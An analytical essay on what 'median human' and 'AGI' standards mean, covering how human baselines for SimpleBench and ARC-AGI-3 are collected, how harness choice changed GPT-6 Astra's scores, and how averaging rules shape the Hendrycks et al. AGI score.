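Most people alive can't program, and most can't speak Mandarin. The median score of all humans on a test of either is therefore zero. By this measure, a machine that knows no Mandarin matches the median human at it, and a phrasebook app does better. The same is true of surgery, tax law, playing the violin and almost every other skill that only a minority of people spend years learning.

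The median person has decades of practice at folding clothes, getting dressed, washing up, carrying a full cup across a room and finding the scissors in a drawer. By Erdil's reasoning, that person is already close to the best at all of these tasks.

If a machine had to beat the median of all humans on 100 tasks, half of them specialised and half everyday, it could tick off the specialised half as soon as it had a slight ability in each. The everyday half is largely physical, so a machine without a capable body would get stuck there. When someone using this standard reports that only physical skills are left, as Thompson nearly does, robotics may well have lagged behind. But the standard also requires very little ability in law, medicine and programming, so the list would have shrunk this way even if machines were still mediocre at all of them.

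Everyday mental skills can also stay on the list. Todd's examples of what models did worse than almost all humans include organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, dealing with people who are trying to cheat them, and learning from experience over more than about a week. Later models may have closed some of these gaps, but the examples show why Thompson's remaining items include adaptive learning as well as a body.

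Morris and colleagues avoid the zero median by changing the population for each task. Another way to avoid it is to leave out tasks that most people can't do. Morris and colleagues attribute a definition of this kind to Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, in which AGI is a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Leaving them out removes the absurd results for Mandarin, but also removes most professional work from the test.

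A tester could instead train the median person before comparing her with the machine. She scores zero at programming mostly because she never studied it, and a month's course would give her a meaningful score to compare with the machine's. This comes close to a definition by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who asks whether a machine can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human. Choosing how much training to give is difficult. After a month of Mandarin, she could greet people and shakily order in a restaurant, while after four years she might be able to discuss politics.

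### The median person and the median on everything

Even after a definition specifies the population, "performs at the level of the median human" is ambiguous. It could describe a machine with an ordinary person's mixture of strengths and weaknesses, or one that reaches the median on every ability, which very few ordinary people do.

If ten abilities are independent, the share of a population at or above the median on all of them is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, because each ability halves the number of people who qualify. This figure is the author's own calculation, not a published result.

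Real abilities tend to be correlated, which raises the share of people who reach the median on all ten. Suppose that the scores are jointly normal (they follow bell curves) and that every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5. Such scores arise if each person has one general factor *G* and ten specific factors *S*₁ to *S*₁₀, all drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, and each ability is *G* plus its own *S*. A person reaches the median on an ability when *G* + *S* is at least zero, that is, when *S* is at least −*G*. Since the curve is symmetric, −*G* is also a draw from it, so a person reaches the median on all ten when −*G* is the smallest of eleven independent draws. Each draw is equally likely to be the smallest, so the share is 1 in 11.

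Requiring a machine to reach the median on all ten abilities thus holds it to a standard that about 91% of people fail. Under the same assumptions, if the list had 100 abilities, only 1 person in 101 would meet the standard.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties and write that a system above the median on all ten can match the cognitive capabilities of "at least 50% of the human sample". This is true of each faculty separately. But a system only just above every median matches a person on all ten faculties only if that person is at or below the median on each. By symmetry with the calculation above, that describes 1 person in 11, and nearly everyone else would beat the system on at least one faculty.

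Gilbert Daniels, a US Air Force scientist, found a similar effect in body measurements. In *The "Average Man"?* (1952), he used the records of 4,063 airmen and chose ten measurements useful for designing clothes. He called a man "approximately average" on a measurement if he fell roughly within the middle 25 to 30% of the group. He found that 1,055 men were approximately average in height. Of those, 302 also had an average chest, and 143 of these had average sleeve length as well. The number kept falling as he added measurements, and no one was approximately average on all ten.

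Daniels checked 100 measurements of one of the two men who had lasted until the ninth step, and only 62 fell in the middle 40% of the population. His test differs from the median-on-everything standard because it covers body sizes rather than abilities. It is also stricter, since a man with unusually long arms fails it, whereas a person with an unusually good memory passes the memory part of an AGI test. But in both cases, a list of averages may describe nobody, even if each one is accurate. Thompson's portrait of a median woman, assembled from typical figures, has this weakness.

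### Whether most humans should pass

A common argument against strict definitions of AGI is that most humans would fail them. People are the standard example of general intelligence, so a test that most people fail must be measuring something else. The argument works best against definitions that require a machine to do anything that any human can do. Some people can write a symphony and others can prove a new theorem, but no one has ever had all the abilities that such a definition requires of a single machine.

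Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) reason along these lines in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*. According to a summary by Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, they arrange the evidence for general intelligence in three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the second includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They hold that the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and that AGI doesn't require superintelligence. Almost no humans reach the second tier, but Chen and colleagues treat the tiers as increasingly strong evidence, not requirements, so a person who has never won a medal can still be generally intelligent.

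The argument also counts against some median-human definitions, even though they look modest. If a machine has to reach the median on every item of a long list, most people fail the definition too, as the ten-ability calculation shows. A definition that ordinary people can pass has to allow some scores below the median.

Todd replies that beating randomly selected people isn't very interesting, because "We don't hire randomly selected humans to do most jobs", but people who specialise. He argues that this higher standard matters because an AI with a narrower range than people remains a tool, while one that could do almost everything they do would be more like an expansion of the workforce, with much larger effects on growth and human control.

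Specialists are the right comparison for predicting effects on employment, because a machine that is to replace a workforce has to supply all the skills that the workforce divides among its members, whether in one model or in several. A defender of the median could call this unfair, since no single employee is expected to be a surgeon, a translator and an accountant, but the machine would be replacing all three workers.

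"General intelligence" need not mean specialist skill. An adult who has never learned a trade can hold a conversation, plan a journey and cope when the train is cancelled. A machine that could do all this equally well would have an ability worth naming, and a median-human definition can name it, as long as nobody treats the definition as a forecast about jobs. The median human can't do a company's accounts, so an employer who hears that median-human AGI has arrived still doesn't know whether it can do them.

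## How human baselines are collected and compared

A human baseline is the measured score of a sample of people on the same test the machine takes. A definition of AGI that names a reference class has no pass mark until someone tests people from that class.

### From recruits to a score

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a language model plans train journeys as well as the median adult. She has written sixty problems, each with a timetable and a list of the traveller's wishes, and now needs people to attempt them. Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol for such comparisons, which she can follow for many of her decisions.

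The tester first recruits a sample of adults, which Burnell and colleagues want to be large and demographically representative. They require at least an upper secondary education because real-world tasks call on knowledge and abilities that usually develop fully only in adulthood, with the help of schooling. If the tester recruits from a forum for railway enthusiasts, the median will be too high, and recruiting more people from the same forum won't correct it.

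The people and the model need the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools. Picking the best of four itineraries is easier than writing one, so a model's score on the first task can't be compared with people's scores on the second. If the model can call a route-planning program and the volunteers can't, the tester is comparing the volunteers with the program.

The protocol recommends measuring speed but leaves time limits and pay to the tester. Volunteers who get ten minutes for sixty timetables will guess. Volunteers on a flat fee have little reason to check their answers, but a bonus for each correct answer can tempt them to skip the hard ones. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a few participants in the human testing for its benchmark of unfamiliar environments rushed through the games and abandoned the difficult ones, apparently because they had misunderstood a $5 bonus for each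 game solved. The researchers excluded those sessions, which was reasonable, but testers should set exclusion rules before they see any results, because dropping poor performers raises the baseline.

Practice is the hardest condition to equalise. The volunteers may have planned a few dozen journeys, while the model may have read millions of itineraries, as well as the sixty problems if they were ever online. Burnell and colleagues therefore want private test questions and an independent audit of the tasks and results. Even private questions may resemble the training data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the ARC-AGI benchmarks, found a sign of this when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of grid puzzles. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers and matched each number to the correct colour in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't explain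 the colour code or name the benchmark.

To score the model, the tester works out what share of the sample it outperforms. If it beats 120 of 200 people, it is at the 60th percentile. The score also needs a margin of error. Burnell and colleagues attribute uncertainty mainly to poor or repetitive tasks, to tests that miss the ability they are meant to measure, and to the randomness of models, which can give very different answers to the same question. A different 200 people would also have produced a slightly different median. With a small sample, this variation can become the largest source of error.

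Burnell and colleagues illustrate their protocol only with hypothetical systems, so it remains a plan. Developers don't always publish enough to show how closely their own baselines follow it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took a test, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the machine's. It also asks developers without a human baseline to explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading models from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable differences. Three reports from one field can't establish what is normal across AI research, but a misleading comparison in these tests could have serious consequences.

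### Nine people on SimpleBench

SimpleBench has over 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and verbal traps. Its makers designed it so that people with no specialist knowledge would beat the best models. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* gives a human baseline of 83.7%, from a "small sample of nine participants". In November 2026 the page still listed Claude Fable as the top model, at 81.9%. But Tabbit, a website that describes AI benchmarks, reports that the leaderboard had Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6%, which would put it above the human baseline.

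Nine people are too few to support that conclusion. Researchers usually express the uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true average in 95% of random samples. For nine people, the interval extends 2.31 × *s*/√9 on each side of their average, where *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely their scores vary.

Even without the individual scores, we can estimate how much they would vary by luck alone. This depends on how many questions each person answered. If each answered 25, and all nine were equally able, with an 83.7% chance of getting any question right, luck would give their scores a standard deviation of √(0.837 × 0.163 / 25), or about 7.4 percentage points. The margin is then 2.31 × 7.4 / 3, or 5.7 points, and the range runs from 78% to 89%. Real people also differ in ability, which widens the range. If *s* is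 10 points, it runs from 76% to 91%.

Fable 5.1's score is inside both ranges, so on these assumptions the average person could be better or worse than the model at these questions. With *s* at 10 points, the benchmark would need about 50 people to shrink the margin to the 2.9 points that separate the two scores. The small sample also weakens the page's claim that people are still ahead, which rests on a gap of 1.8 points. Nine people were enough when the gap was large, as it was for OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored 41.7%, far below any plausible human average. By November 2025, when SimpleBench listed Gemini 3 Pro Preview in first place with 76.4%, the gap was already close to the smallest that a sample of nine could detect.

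These figures describe the average person, but a median-human definition needs the median. A range for the median is simple to calculate because each randomly chosen person has an even chance of scoring below it. With nine people, the true median falls outside the range between the second-lowest and second-highest scores only if at least eight of them score on the same side of it. The probability of that is 20/512, or about 4%, so the range is a 96% interval for the median, however the scores are distributed. That interval could easily be 20 points wide.

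All these calculations assume the nine people were a random sample. If they were friends of the test's makers, for example, the true uncertainty is larger by an amount that no formula can determine.

The people and the models may also have been tested under different conditions. SimpleBench averages each model's score over five runs, which reduces the effect of luck. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, quotes the standard prompt, which describes the model as an expert at reasoning who always picks "the most realistic answer". This is useful advice on a test full of trick questions, so the models had an advantage unless the nine people received it too. The human baseline on SimpleBench is therefore too uncertain to settle whether Thompson is right that average people have lost their lead on text-only benchmarks.

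### What counts as human level on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 has far more human data. Its makers tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458. Each person tried about nine games in a 90-minute session and received $115 to $140 plus bonuses. A game shows a grid of coloured cells, and the player can press a few keys or click on a cell. Players got no instructions and only one attempt at each game. Staff prompted them to finish a game after 20 minutes, and they had to stop after 30.

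The participants varied in age, education, income and occupation, but ARC Prize calls them an "uncontrolled panel", so they aren't the representative sample that Burnell and colleagues want. People who can visit a testing centre in San Francisco on a weekday may differ from other adults in ways that affect how well they solve puzzles.

The best-known result is that humans can solve 100% of the games. About ten people attempted each game, and the makers kept it if at least two finished every level. They revised or left out games that failed this rule. The 100% figure therefore doesn't mean that anyone solved all the games, or that most people who tried a game finished it. The rule is lenient. If only one person in five can finish a game, it still has about a 62% chance of qualifying when ten people try it (1 − 0.8^10 − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8^9).

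The published records of the 25 public games show that players often fail to finish solvable games. Players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In 15 of the games, fewer than half of the players finished, so the median player didn't. In the game bp35, only two of 14 players cleared all nine levels, although at least eight others cleared six or more.

ARC-AGI-3's official score measures efficiency rather than the number of games finished. The baseline *h* for each level is the upper-median number of actions among the people who completed it. A machine that completes the level in *a* actions scores (*h*/*a*)², capped at 115%. Matching the baseline scores 100%, and taking twice as many actions scores 25%. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* also squares the cap, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's post both give 115%.

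A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1. An unfinished level scores zero, and the total for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a nine-level game, the weights add up to 45, and the first eight levels account for 36. A player who completes those eight levels in as many actions as the baseline but fails the ninth scores 36/45, or 80%. Taking twice as many actions on the same eight levels lowers the score to 20%.

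OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the public records that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI sells one of the tested systems and benefits from a low human figure, but others can check the estimate against the same records. The scoring rules also make it plausible. People who don't finish a game lose its most valuable levels, and slow players lose more under the squared formula than fast players gain. Someone who needs half the baseline's actions on a level gets 115% and someone who needs double gets 25%, so the two average 70%.

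| Claim about people | What it measures | Who counts | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can solve 100% | Whether at least two people finished each game | The most successful players | All 135 |
| They finish 42% of attempts | Games finished | Everyone in the public records | 25 public |
| They score 48% on average | Efficiency, with zero for unfinished levels | All testers, by OpenAI's estimate | 25 public |
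| The human baseline is 100% | Actions needed for a level | Only people who completed that level | All 135 |

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, its makers said that humans can solve 100% of its games, while the best models score below 1%. momom2, a commenter on an online forum, called this "basically p-hacking", meaning that the makers had chosen their measures to get the result they wanted. The comparison was misleading, because the human figure is the share of games that at least one person finished, while the model figure is an efficiency score. But the gap was real, since an average player measured the same way as the models would have scored 48%, far above the best model score at the time, 0.5%.

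momom2 also complained that the test comes close to a yes-or-no measure of whether a machine matches the best human. That goes too far. The baseline is a median player, and a machine that needs 1.4 times as many actions still gets about half the credit. ARC Prize did originally use the second-best player on each level, but replaced that baseline because one lucky early choice could determine it.

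### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 tested models on 55 semi-private games, which are available only through the developers' servers. Both of GPT-6 Astra's well-known scores come from this set. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for every level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before answering.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
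|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, Astra writes notes and chooses which to keep, but loses the private reasoning behind its earlier moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the private reasoning between requests and condenses the record when it grows too long, a step called compaction.

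OpenAI had argued in July 2026 that these features matter, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% on the benchmark. It found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages when the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

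ARC Prize kept the harness minimal so that every company's model would face the same interface, and because harnesses can be tailored to particular games. In early tests, researchers built harnesses after seeing a few of the public games. One, from Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such harnesses measure how well people have prepared a system for particular games, and that a future AGI won't need this help. ARC Prize still holds that an AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

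The objection to specially built harnesses doesn't apply well to the Provider Adapter. It keeps earlier reasoning and compacts long records, which are general features that OpenAI also uses in ChatGPT and its coding product, and they contain no strategy for the games. *ARC-AGI-3* predicted that the best general ideas from harness research would end up in the companies' products. ARC Prize now reports both results because, according to its testing policy, the two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions".

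The Provider Adapter seems fairer than the Standard harness for comparing Astra with a person, because the people in San Francisco also remembered why they had made their last move. Burnell and colleagues similarly recommend testing a system whole, including its built-in tools. They acknowledge that a model then seems to become more intelligent when someone improves its harness, as if giving a person a calculator made them more intelligent. But unlike a calculator, memory of one's own reasoning is part of what a person brings to any test. The Standard harness is better for comparing models, because it gives every company's model the same limited memory.

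Models have to be compared using the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over Sol. TNW also notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. With no reasoning, Astra had little private reasoning to preserve, so the gain probably came from how the adapter handled the record of earlier play.

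At its higher reasoning settings, Astra scored above the estimated human average of 48% with either harness, so the choice of harness matters less for a median-human definition than the argument suggests. The 48% is for the public games. Astra played the semi-private games, which are harder for both people and machines, so the average person would probably have scored lower on them. The harness does determine whether Astra also matched the people who completed each level. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. A tester quoted on OpenAI's launch page described this as "effectively reaching human parity", which understates the result if the comparison is with everyone who tried the games.

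### Notes, retries and money

ARC Prize says that people and models received identical information on ARC-AGI-3, but people saw coloured pictures while models read each grid as text. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the text format was not a major obstacle, because models could solve some of the games in that format once they had a good harness. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that perception rather than planning determines performance on the benchmark. If so, part of the early gap between people and models came from how the test presented its games.

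The limits on effort differed too. People had about 20 minutes for a game and could take as many actions as they could fit in, while the testers stopped a model once it had used five times the human median number of actions on a level. According to ARC Prize's documentation, a model's reasoning steps and tool calls don't count as actions because they don't change the game. People's thinking doesn't count as actions either, but they had to do it in their heads and within the time limit.

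This difference grows when a machine can write programs. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find its way, handle combat and predict where the patrols would go. A player with a working copy of the game can try a hundred routes there and then make only the best moves in the real game. The human participants had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. For a direct comparison, a tester could give people paper and a programming environment, but most adults can't program, so equal access would leave them almost as far behind as before.

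Whether a tool is fair depends on what the test is for. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a memory test about historical events, which no longer measures memory if the system can search the internet. Searching would be acceptable in a test of whether the system can write a reliable encyclopedia entry, as long as the human participants can search too.

Allowing repeated attempts can change a result even more than allowing tools. Suppose a person and a machine each have a 40% chance of solving a puzzle, but the machine gets five independent tries and the tester counts the best one. The machine's success rate rises to 1 − 0.6^5, or 92%, although its ability is the same as the person's. SimpleBench avoids this problem by averaging the five runs. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's headline score for each harness is the best from six reasoning settings, whereas a person had one attempt at each game.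 This hardly matters with the Provider Adapter, because all six scores are above 96%. With the Standard harness, the scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%, and at the three lowest settings Astra would fall below the estimated human average.

A score can also depend on whether the system was exposed to the games beforehand. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, announced that its harness had raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from an official 30.16% to 99.95%. The company was reporting on its own product, and the result would mean little if the test used the public games, because the benchmark's makers have released a program that scores 100% on those by replaying recorded human moves.

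A definition of AGI that sets no budget doesn't account for the difference in cost between human and AI performance. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, and the 62.7% run cost about $475 per game. ARC Prize paid its human participants roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. It suggests that the energy used by a person's brain might be a closer comparison, and prices that at less than a tenth of a cent per game. But the charge for using Astra covers chips, buildings and staff as well as electricity, so it isn't comparable to the energy cost of a brain. An employer would compare it with the wage. Since people finished 42% of their attempts at the public games, each finished game cost about $35 including the bonus, roughly a tenth of what Astra cost on its harder set.

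## Adding up ability tests into one AGI score

AGI covers many abilities, so no single comparison with people can show that a machine has reached it. *A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, combines tests of a well-educated adult's abilities into one score, and a machine that scores 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%.

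### The theory behind the battery

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He attributed this to a single general ability, which psychologists call *g*. Later researchers applied factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying quantities that would account for the correlations among many scores, and found clusters of related abilities beneath the general one.

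The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after three of these researchers, arranges abilities in three layers. The top layer is the general ability. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallized knowledge (what a person has learned). The bottom layer contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as remembering a list of words. Most major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow this scheme, and Hendrycks and colleagues call it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence.

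Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten domains from the theory's broad abilities and give each one 10 points. Fluid reasoning predicts people's results on other tests well, which would be a reason to give it more weight, but they weight the domains equally because the prediction may not hold for machines. The table gives an example from each domain and the points the two models earned.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
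|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the missing pattern in a grid | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
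| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story after two days' worth of other experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Tell which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

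Thompson quoted 58% for GPT-5, but the current version of the paper gives 57%. In August 2026 the project's web page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, with no total for any 2026 model. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) took its machine scores from the original paper. Hendrycks and colleagues invite others to grade newer systems, so unofficial totals may exist.

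### How the tests changed for machines

*A Definition of AGI* uses some human tests with little change. For science and history, it requires the top mark of 5 on the AP exams, which American pupils can take for university credit. According to the paper, that mark often puts a pupil at about the 80th percentile or better among those who take the exam.

Raven's Progressive Matrices is a standard test of fluid reasoning in which a person sees a three-by-three grid of patterns with the last one missing and has to work out the rule to complete it. Hendrycks and colleagues keep two private sets of these puzzles and present them to a model in words and in pictures. In each form, a model earns no points below the human median, one point from the median up to the 90th percentile, and two points at the 90th percentile or above. GPT-5 earned two of the four available points.

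Unlike a person tested from memory, a model can answer questions about a story by rereading it in its context window, the text it can take in at once. To prevent this in their tests of memory storage, Hendrycks and colleagues start a new session before asking the questions, switch off external tools, and in many of the tests require 48 hours' worth of other experiences in between. GPT-5 scored zero on all the memory storage tests.

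A model can score zero for an ability it partly has, because most items in this battery have a pass mark. A model earns the four points for avoiding false statements only if its error rate on a set of factual questions is below 5%, so one that cut its error rate from 60% to 6% would still earn zero. Visual reasoning requires more than 80% on each of five benchmarks, so GPT-5 may be good at some kinds of visual reasoning despite its zero there.

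The human standard also varies from item to item. A model needs to match a typical well-educated adult at listing uses for a pencil, but full marks require the 90th percentile on Raven's puzzles and solving multivariate calculus problems in mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list. Very few people would qualify, since few reach even the median on every ability in a long list. The paper reports results for GPT-4 and GPT-5 but not for people, so we don't know what a real well-educated adult would score. It could be 95% or 75%, and GPT-5's 57% would be much closer to human performance in the second case.

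### Motor skills

*A Definition of AGI* leaves out motor skills and the sense of touch because it aims to test a machine's mind, not the quality of its sensors and moving parts. A few of its tasks relate to movement, but none requires a model to handle an object. In one, the model looks at a picture of a suitcase and picks the path that the zip should follow. In another, it moves a mouse pointer to draw circles quickly.

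*A Definition of AGI* lists this omission as a limitation and gives as its example the kinesthetic abilities in a rival theory, Howard Gardner's multiple intelligences. But Kevin McGrew, a leading Cattell-Horn-Carroll theorist and a co-author of the paper, also includes kinesthetic, tactile and psychomotor abilities in his own list of broad abilities, which is reproduced in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*. So Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory doesn't require the omission, which is a choice about what to count as intelligence.

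### Mean, minimum or geometric mean

GPT-5's overall AGI score is 57% or 0%, depending on the formula used to combine its ten domain scores. As percentages, those scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their arithmetic mean is 570/10, or 57%. Their minimum is 0%, the score for memory storage. Their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is also 0% because one score is zero.

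No domain can score above 100%, so the total reaches 100% only when every domain does, whether it is calculated as an arithmetic mean, a geometric mean or a minimum. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics on this battery, so becoming a better mathematician would not raise its total. Under the official definition, which requires 100%, a strength in one domain can't make up for a weakness in another. It can when people read the total as a measure of progress or treat a lower figure as good enough. With a pass mark of 90%, a machine with no memory storage could pass if it had full marks on everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this case themselves, compare it to amnesia and recommend publishing all ten scores beside the total.

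Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that averaging makes unbalanced systems look more capable than they are. He puts the competing formulas into one family, the generalized means. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the mean with exponent *p* is

((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at *p* = −1, and approaches the lowest score as *p* goes to minus infinity. Lowering *p* gives weak scores more influence on the result and strong scores less.

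The table shows how GPT-5's total would change if only its memory storage improved. The figures are calculated from the paper's domain scores.

| Memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 57% | 39% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 58% | 49% | 37% | 10% |
| 30% | 60% | 54% | 49% | 30% |

The arithmetic mean barely changes when a machine goes from forming no new memories to forming some. The geometric mean has the opposite fault. It is most sensitive where the battery's measurement is coarsest, jumping from 0% to 39% for an improvement of a single percentage point. The battery can't detect an improvement that small because it awards only whole points, so a domain can score 0% or 10% but nothing in between.

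Fourati keeps the geometric mean from being zero by replacing each zero score with one millionth of full marks, and reports a mean of 16% for GPT-5. (He used the 58% version of the scores. With the current ones, the figure is 15%.) But the result depends on the substitute, and nothing about GPT-5 determines which substitute is right. One thousandth of full marks gives 31%, and one hundredth gives 39%.

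Fourati prefers the average over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. This measure has the same weakness, since replacing GPT-5's zero with 1% of full marks raises its score from 24% to about 36%. He supports the 24% figure by noting that it is close to the 18% that a version of GPT-5 scored on the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles, while the mean of 58% is not. This is weak evidence, because a score on one set of puzzles depends on how hard its makers made them, so there is no reason it should equal an average over ten human abilities.

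The strict formulas are also sensitive to how the theory divides up the mind. McGrew's list treats long-term storage and retrieval as one broad ability, while *A Definition of AGI* follows a newer version of the theory that separates them. Averaging GPT-5's 0% for storage and 40% for retrieval into a single score of 20% would leave nine domains. The minimum would rise from 0% to 20% and the geometric mean from 0% to 54%, although the model is the same. The arithmetic mean would rise only from 57% to 61%.

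Choosing between these rules requires deciding which weaknesses matter. Models can partly work around poor memory storage, for example. A long context window can hold a whole project, and saved notes can carry information from one session to another. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that long contexts take a lot of computation and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. A mean is reasonable if the model only has to answer a letter, because it loses little by forgetting everything afterwards. A minimum is closer to the truth if the model has to learn a job over six months, since forgetting could then ruin everything else it does well.

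A definition of AGI that requires a body needs a minimum score for physical skill, because a machine without a body could still have a high average. Suppose physical skill became an eleventh domain with the same weight as the others. A machine with full marks on the first ten and no body would average 91%, and GPT-5 would drop only from 57% to 52%.

### Whether one ability predicts another

The discussion so far has been about how to combine scores, and has assumed that each score measures in an AI what it measures in people. Human tests are useful largely because of the correlations that Spearman noticed. Suppose every pair of mental tests correlates at 0.5, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. One test predicts an untested ability with a correlation of 0.5. The average of ten tests predicts it with a correlation of about 0.67, because the luck and special talents involved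 in each test partly cancel out. (For *k* tests with correlation *r*, the formula is *r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).) If *r* were zero, no number of tests would help predict an untested ability.

Models' scores on different benchmarks correlate, so a model that beats its rivals at one kind of written test will probably beat them at others. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 50% in typical human samples. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) also found a general factor across 156 models and 10 benchmarks.

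Ilić and Gignac nevertheless declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence. Their tests were narrower than a full human test battery, and they would expect AGI to be evident in spatial as well as verbal tests. They also note that the tests given to the models were very long, with a median of 300 questions. Longer tests have less random error, which strengthens correlations, and people can't sit through that many questions.

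Another reason for caution is that models' scores on different tests can rise together even if the underlying abilities are unrelated. Krakauer (2026) raises this problem in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, noting that early models are bad at everything and later ones are good at everything. Similarly, across a hundred years of cars, top speed would correlate with radio quality because engineers improved both, even though a better radio doesn't make a car faster. Most models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and companies work to improve their scores on well-known benchmarks, whereas a psychologist testing a sample of adults faces none of these problems.

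Krakauer therefore looked at how the correlations changed over time. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, the first factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. Among models from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to release models that reason at length before answering, it accounted for only 64%. This would fit a split between models that are good at long reasoning and models that are good at recall. But the first figure comes from eight models and the second from four, and Krakauer calls such results provisional. Percentages from so few benchmarks also aren't directly comparable with those from human tests, because the first factor's share depends on the number of tests. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the first factor accounts for 63% of the variation with four tests and 55% with ten.

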